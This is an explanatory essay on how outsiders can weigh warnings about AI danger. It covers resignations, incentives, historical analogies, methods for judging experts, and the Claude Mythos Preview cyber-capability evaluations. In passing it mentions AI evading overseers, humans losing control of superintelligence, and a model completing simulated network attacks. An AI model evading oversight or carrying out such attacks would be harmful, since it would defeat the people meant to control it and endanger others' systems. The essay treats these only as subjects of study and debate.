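Public critics can also gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups that oppose AI companies, according to Big Technology. Wilcox says a communications firm sought interviews for Coxon, and Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that researchers at non-profit groups, some with funders connected to effective altruism, quickly amplified his posts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own before asking people in AI safety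 for advice. If so, the publicity helps explain why so many people heard him, but not why he left. He knew exactly when his shares were due but couldn't have counted on an audience of 100 million.

His resignation is therefore good evidence that he believes what he said. It is weaker evidence of the danger itself, because by his own account he was only saying in public what researchers discuss in private, not revealing secrets.

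The number of people who resign with a warning also matters. Suppose 5,000 people work at the leading companies, and in a given period each has a one-in-1,000 chance of resigning with a warning if the fears are unfounded and a one-in-500 chance if they are sound. At least one person will almost certainly do so either way, so the news that somebody has is nearly worthless as evidence, but the total would be informative. Exactly ten such resignations would favour the fears by about seven to one, while exactly five would count against them by more than four to one. Alexander mentions dozens of people who have left and spoken out, but nobody knows how many to expect if the fears are unfounded.

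### People funded to worry

Campaigners and researchers at non-profit groups usually own no shares that rise when AI seems powerful, and many want to stop the companies, so their warnings are unlikely to be marketing. But their salaries depend on donors who think the danger is serious, and a researcher who decided it was negligible might have to find another job. Many also chose the work because they were already worried. Their general expressions of alarm therefore add little evidence beyond their arguments.

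Some of the money also comes from people connected to the companies. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism through his philanthropy. The centre has placed fellows in newsrooms including the Guardian. Those newsrooms have good reason to disclose the funding, but the funding doesn't show that a donor dictated any article. When a funded group publishes a test or a count of incidents, outsiders can check the method and data, which is more useful than guessing what the donors wanted.

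### The people who reassure

The same discount applies to those who say the fears are exaggerated. Huang admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. A pause in AI development would threaten Nvidia's chip sales, so we would expect Huang to sound reassuring whether or not the danger was real. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company that Astral Codex Ten values at $3 billion. Sacks, who says regulation would crush start-ups, has spent much of his career investing in them. These interests don't make them wrong, but if Huang announced that AI might well kill everyone, his warning would be much stronger evidence than his reassurance is now. A safety campaigner who publicly concluded that the danger was tiny would also deserve extra attention.

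People who reassure the public about AI also have interests, even when they don't represent a company. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Washington think tank CSIS, says that companies and commentators have learned to use apocalypse to gain attention. That may be true, but readers tired of doom are an audience too, and Lewis tells them with complete certainty that the warners are wrong. Listening only to academics doesn't avoid the problem either. In ten of the 17 interviews on regulatory capture, experts named the industry's influence over academics as a concern.

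### Edison's rival and the cigarette companies

In the late 1880s Thomas Edison was selling direct current, while George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which could carry power cheaply over long distances. Edison warned that alternating current was deadly. He supported public demonstrations in which it killed dogs and other animals, and recommended it for the electric chair. He had a financial motive, but he also seems to have believed what he said. Badly insulated overhead wires were killing people, including a lineman named John Feeks, who died in the wires above a New York street in 1889 in front of a crowd. Edison was right that alternating current could kill, but he was wrong that people couldn't use it safely, since nearly every home now uses it.

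Edison sold direct current and warned the public about his rivals' alternating current. If AI companies behave like him, they will warn most loudly about products they don't sell. Anthropic partly fits this pattern. Amodei has compared exporting advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Wilcox accuses the company of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with its own. Readers should be more careful with those warnings than with Anthropic's warnings about itself. The comparison doesn't fit Anthropic's warnings about itself because Edison never told customers that direct current might kill them all. Another difference is that people could test Edison's claims by counting accidents.

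The cigarette companies had the opposite strategy. Kayser-Bril describes how their executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the growing evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to say that more research was needed rather than attack the findings directly, and they paid for research that kept the question open. Hansen and Tickner report that other industries have since recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if someone links their products to a hazard. Complaints about over-regulation were part of the same strategy.

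If this precedent holds, a company with a dangerous product will deny the danger, pay to create doubt about it and keep insiders quiet. The alleged restrictive agreements at OpenAI fit this pattern, as does the defence by Meta and YouTube in a 2026 trial over addictive design, where their experts argued that the evidence against the products was too weak. But the heads of several AI companies have volunteered that AI might wipe out humanity, whereas cigarette makers volunteered no such warning about smoking. Kayser-Bril similarly argues that technology companies still ask for more research when critics blame their other products for harm, but point to future threats when the product is AI. A critic can call either response self-serving, which makes the charge of self-interest hard to disprove.

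The tobacco comparison is also a poor reason to assume that people who doubt the extinction warnings are dishonest. By 1953 researchers had found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers, and tobacco companies spent decades disputing that evidence. Nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence, so a sceptic may be honestly unconvinced, even if a chip company pays his salary.

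## How can an outsider check a new warning?

An outsider can check whether a warning gives a date, or whether anyone independent has tested it, without guessing at anyone's motives. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), offers a method for citizens who have to vote on issues involving science they can't follow. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on the US National Security Council, offer another in *Warnings* (2017), meant to identify the few people whose predictions of disaster will come true.

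### Judging the people instead of the science

Anderson thinks most people can judge the scientists who vouch for a climate model, even though they can't judge the model itself. She assumes they have only a high-school education and an internet connection.

| What the layperson judges | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | The person's place on a ladder from layperson to leader of the field |
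| Honesty | Marks against: money from someone with a stake in the claim, past fraud or plagiarism, cherry-picked data, misrepresenting opponents |
| Responsibility | Marks against: withholding data, avoiding peer review, going to the press before the experts, repeating a refuted claim, promoting crackpot theories or publishing with people who do |
| Consensus | Reviews of the published research, surveys of experts, statements by bodies such as national academies |

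The ladder has eight rungs. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree in a distant subject and then scientists from other fields. Outsiders with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics, come next, followed by people with a doctorate in the field itself. The top three rungs are for scientists who publish in the field, those whose findings other experts build on, and leaders who have won major prizes or changed how the field works. Anderson gives these three far more weight than the rest.

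Her most useful idea is that a layperson can tell whether someone has answered an objection without knowing whether the answer is right. In her example, a man who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists the fossils that connect four-legged land animals to whales, and the man repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A layperson can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist without knowing any anatomy. If he had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but a layperson couldn't have faulted him for failing to answer.

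The method works well for climate change. Anderson found a survey of published papers in which 75 per cent endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25 per cent took no position and none rejected it. For AI, the informed groups still disagreed after eight weeks of debate, ending at 20 and 0.12 per cent. Anderson advises suspending judgement when there is no consensus. That is reasonable advice about what to believe, but voters may still have to decide whether to support inspections before the experts agree.

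The ladder is also less useful when a question spans several fields. Hinton is on the top rung for machine learning, but not for biology or politics.

### Clarke and Eddy's test

Cassandra was a princess of Troy who could see the future, but a god had cursed her so that nobody would believe her. Clarke and Eddy use her name for experts who correctly warn of a disaster and get ignored. According to Shelf Awareness, their book *Warnings* (2017) has seven case studies of such warnings, including ones about Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the rise of the Islamic State.

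Clarke and Eddy used these cases to build what they call the Cassandra coefficient, a set of 24 factors under four headings. Garber's review, *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), explains that analysts weigh these factors by judgement because there is no formula.

- *The person.* A Cassandra is a proven expert who relies on data and feels personally responsible for giving the warning. Anxiety, an off-putting manner and a habit of questioning what others accept are also typical.
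- *The danger.* It has never happened before, sounds outlandish or is so large that people don't want to think about it.
- *The decision-makers.* Nobody is clearly in charge, or those who are have other plans, lack the training to follow the data or settle for half-measures.
- *The critics.* They dismiss the warning without disputing the data, protect their own interests or say that now is not the time.

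Clarke considers the person giving the warning most important. In a video for Big Think, he says Cassandras have typically never predicted a disaster before, unlike people who predict a new one every year. He also told an MIT audience that Cassandras repeatedly give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. This request is the best part of the test, because a person with weak evidence has more to lose by asking experts to find errors.

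Many of the other factors help explain why people ignore a warning, but they don't show whether it is true, because false warnings can share them. Walter Wagner feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, which had never happened before and sounded outlandish. A false warning can also reach an official who has other plans and no training in physics.

The more serious objection is that Clarke and Eddy chose their main cases knowing how they ended. Clarke says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that he had noticed how often investigations after disasters turn up an expert who saw the disaster coming, and that he went looking for what those experts had in common. Those investigations don't turn up experts who predicted disasters that never came.

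Suppose 1,000 people warn of disasters and ten turn out to be right. Someone who studies those ten may find that nine are stubborn experts with plenty of data. But if 60 per cent of the 990 mistaken people also fit that description, then only 9 of the 603 people who fit it are right. That is 1.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for everyone who gives a warning. Clarke and Eddy would have needed to study the mistaken people just as closely to know whether the description helps.

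Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes this complaint from a professional investor's experience. The book praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but the reviewer says thousands of equally competent people warn that something is wrong with some company. He ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. When he tried the test on several other warnings, including ones about al-Qaeda's plans in the 1990s and the shortage of internet addresses, the answer was "maybe" each time.

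The second half of the book is a fairer trial because it applies the test to seven dangers whose outcome nobody knew in 2017. One is AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky giving the warning. Another is a pandemic, which arrived within three years. This is a modest success for the test, since many epidemiologists already expected a pandemic eventually.

### What Harry Markopolos's persistence proved

An outsider can infer little from persistence, as one of the book's cases shows. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, concluded that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Markopolos first took his evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in 2000. He went six times, by Clarke's count in the Big Think video, and brought formulas and charts that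 the lawyers there didn't understand. The scheme collapsed in December 2008.

He was right every time, but officials couldn't have known that from the number of his visits. Paul Ehrlich also repeated his warnings for decades, and the great famines he predicted never came. An analyst who had discovered a fraud would keep coming back, and so would one with a mistaken obsession. If both are equally likely to make a sixth visit, that visit has a likelihood ratio of 1. A later visit should have swayed the officials only if the analyst brought new evidence or had answered an objection.

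The eight years that passed before the collapse didn't count against Markopolos's warning either. He was describing a fraud already in progress, and a Ponzi scheme can run for as long as new deposits cover the withdrawals.

The SEC could have settled the matter by asking the firms on the other side of Madoff's supposed trades whether the trades had taken place. Bayesian Investor adds that officials didn't need to understand the mathematics, because many finance experts already distrusted Madoff and could have suggested simple ways to catch him in a lie. The same reviewer applied Clarke and Eddy's test to the case and scored Markopolos high, the decision-makers moderate, and the danger and the critics low, which would have given the warning somewhat low priority. He suspects that Clarke and Eddy would have scored it differently, which is a problem for a test that depends so much on judgement.

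### Six checks, cheapest first

The sounder parts of the two methods, together with Goldman's emphasis on past record, make a short list.

1. What event does the warner predict, by what date and with what probability? Without these, nobody can say later whether the warning was right.
2. Does the warner state each causal step? People who know about biology or government can then judge the steps that an AI researcher can't.
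3. Can outsiders examine the evidence? If they can't, they have only the warner's honesty and judgement to rely on.
4. Has anyone independent tested it? A tester who could have got a different result adds evidence, whereas someone who repeats the warning adds almost none.
5. How have the warner's earlier dated claims turned out? Their score shows how much to trust the warner's probabilities.
6. What would change the warner's mind? If nothing would, the warner's confidence doesn't depend on the facts and so is no guide to them.

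A reader can make the first two checks in a few minutes using only the warning. The next two take some searching, and the last two may require years of old statements or a reply from the warner. Each answer shows which part of a warning to rely on, but the answers don't add up to a score, because a reader can't judge the evidence for a warning by whether it gives a date or a precise forecast.

The list omits fame and persistence because they are weak evidence about the danger. It also omits motives, because an independent tester's result is equally good evidence whoever profits from it.

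### Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent

Hubinger does fairly well on the first check. He specifies an event, the death of all humans, and a deadline, September 2036. His probability is less definite, because "more than 10 per cent" covers both 11 and 90. He would have to choose a single number before anyone could calculate a Brier score for the forecast.

He states some of the steps. According to TechSpot, he worries about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, and he wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet to align it and isn't clearly on track to get one. The post covers how AI might become powerful and why people might lose control of it, but not how everyone would then die or why nobody would prevent it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board the same week, left a similar gap. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*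 (2026), he expects people to permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and says "most people could die" if that happens.

A reader can test the number even if the chain is incomplete. If nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, the chance of extinction by 2036 can't be much higher than the chance of somebody building one by then. To arrive at Hubinger's figure, someone who puts that chance at 50 per cent needs to believe that the remaining steps together are at least 20 per cent likely, and someone who puts it at 15 per cent needs to believe that they are at least 67 per cent likely. A reader who thinks superintelligence before 2036 very improbable can therefore reject the figure without an opinion about alignment.

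On the third check, Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is much stronger than his 10 per cent figure. He leads the team that would be expected to have a plan, and Anthropic could refute him by publishing one. His post doesn't show how he reached the figure, so outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside hear it as a safety engineer's estimate, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. If Hubinger meant it as shorthand, 10 per cent isn't meaningfully different from 5 or 20.

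Nobody can test a prediction of extinction directly, and similar estimates from other people don't make up for that. Axios lists estimates of 10 to 20 per cent from Hinton, up to 20 per cent from Musk, and a 25 per cent chance from Amodei that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's event is much broader than Hubinger's, and people who have worked in the same small field for years haven't reached their figures independently. Testers can examine individual steps in the argument, such as whether a model evades its overseers, but a bad result would support only that step.

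For the fifth check, readers would need to see how Hubinger's forecasts of smaller, earlier events turned out, because a forecast that comes due in 2036 can't provide a track record in time to be useful.

Hubinger's post implies that a convincing alignment plan would lower his estimate, though he doesn't say by how much. It would also help to know what he would conclude if AI systems still couldn't do research without people in 2031. His estimate of 10 per cent is a reason to take the danger seriously, because he is a well-placed specialist. But a reader who adopts that figure is relying almost entirely on his judgement.

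### Was Claude Mythos Preview too capable to release?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It gave about 50 organizations access so they could fix important software first, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

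In the announcement, Anthropic made a claim about what the model could do that was specific enough to test. It also warned that similar capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences could be severe, but it gave no date or probability. Many people shortened the announcement to "too dangerous to release", which left out Anthropic's statement that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs.

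Critics soon called it marketing. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus objected that Anthropic had tested the model under easier conditions than an attacker would face, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the improvement was incremental. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport noted that Mythos had scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known security test, compared with 66.6 per cent for Anthropic's previous best model, and called that solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. Those scores also mean the new model failed about half as often. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety, told Mashable that the company's vague language obscured the evidence and stopped even experts from checking it. Other outsiders disagreed, including the software developer Simon Willison,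 who found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, then provided independent evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports how the model performed in a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

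The institute also acknowledged that it had directed the model to attack and given it access to a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, so Marcus's point about easy conditions applies here too. Because the institute ran only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), Shah reports that a newer version the institute tested in May finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

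The most thorough outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combined about 15 security tests. It found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. According to the review, the model had looked less impressive at first because it was already close to the top score on several older tests and because some testers had used an early version.

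They were less sure that it was much better at *finding* flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, got one minor flaw and four false positives from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it outperformed the AI tools they had used before.

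| | Anthropic's position | Critics' position | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws | Better than all but the most skilled people | An incremental gain, shown under easy conditions | A large advance, but no proof against well-defended systems |
| Finding flaws | Thousands of serious ones, some decades old | Other models can find many of them | Very capable, but the gain over earlier models is unclear |
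| Holding the model back | Necessary until safeguards were ready | A way to attract attention and investment | Nobody tested this directly |

Khlaaf's complaint about secrecy was fair in April, though Anthropic had a good reason for some of the secrecy, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. For many of the findings, the company published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who sees the document later can use the code to confirm that it hasn't been altered. This proves that Anthropic had written those findings down by April, but not that they were true.

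On 22 May, Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026) gave more evidence. Outside security firms checked most of a batch of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious, and Anthropic checked the rest. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic chose the firms and reported the figures itself, so this evidence is less independent than the British test, but it does show that the original claim had some basis.

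The record of the people involved is mixed. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus observes that several of the people who announced GPT-2 at OpenAI in 2019, including Amodei, now run Anthropic. He describes their routine as "Scare, hype, release". GPT-2 was a false alarm in the looser sense, so a reader had reason to discount the Mythos Preview announcement until somebody tested the model. After the British test, the earlier false alarm mattered much less in judging what the model could do.

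Marcus wrote that piece after Anthropic released the next version on 9 June. He pointed out that the world hadn't ended and that anyone who paid could now use the model. But Anthropic had warned about a release without safeguards, and this release had them. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same model as the new Mythos 5 except that it doesn't respond to prompts on certain subjects, including security. As with the Y2K repairs, nobody can observe what would have happened without the precaution.

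Marcus has a better case on the sixth check. Anthropic had said that strong enough safeguards would change its mind. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, but it released one eighteen days later. Its safeguards may have improved quickly, or it may have relaxed its standard. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because Anthropic had never published how good the safeguards had to be. In October it was still limiting the full security capabilities to professionals it had vetted.

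The evidence therefore supports most of what Anthropic claimed about the model's ability to carry out attacks. Whether that ability justified withholding the model from the public depends on how many attacks a release would have enabled and how many repairs it would have sped up. No test of the model alone could measure either. The announcement may also have been good marketing, but that doesn't affect the result of the 32-step test.

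### Where the checks fail

Secrecy is less of a problem for software flaws than for some other dangers, because a flaw is usually safe to describe once it is fixed. Instructions for making a dangerous virus may never be safe to publish. Someone whose evidence is too dangerous to publish can show it to a body like the AI Security Institute, but then the public has to trust that body instead. If nobody independent has seen the evidence, outsiders can't tell a true warning from a bluff.

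Dangers without precursors pose a different problem. Clarke told his MIT audience that people dismiss a danger because it has never happened in their memory, which he calls "first occurrence syndrome". New Orleans, for example, had never flooded as badly as it did after Katrina. Clarke names the climate scientist James Hansen as one candidate for a present-day Cassandra, because Hansen predicts that the sea will rise much faster than most of his colleagues expect. In the Big Think video, Clarke says critics told Hansen that he wasn't following the scientific method. Hansen replied that he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly to satisfy them, and that conclusive data would come too late.

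Hansen's reply is reasonable, but someone with no evidence could say the same. The fourth and fifth checks favour warnings about familiar dangers, since nobody can run a trial of an unprecedented event or have a record of predicting it. Sound and unsound warnings about superintelligence would both fail them. Failing these checks should therefore lower a reader's estimate only when the warner could have offered a test and didn't.

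Checking a warning also takes time. Anderson thinks it unfair to expect citizens to look beyond the first few results of an internet search and the prominent links from them. On 8 April, someone who searched for Mythos Preview would have found Anthropic's claims and people's reactions to them. Epoch AI's review came out two months later, and it takes patience to read. Most people will manage only the first two checks. If a warning passes those, it is often sensible to wait for an independent test, unless the danger might arrive first.

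Because time is short, Clarke and Eddy propose leaving the checking to a National Warning Office in the White House, which would look for disasters no other part of the government is working on. Bayesian Investor considers the office cheap enough to try but doubts that it would make much difference. The SEC, after all, already had the job of investigating fraud when Markopolos brought it his charts.
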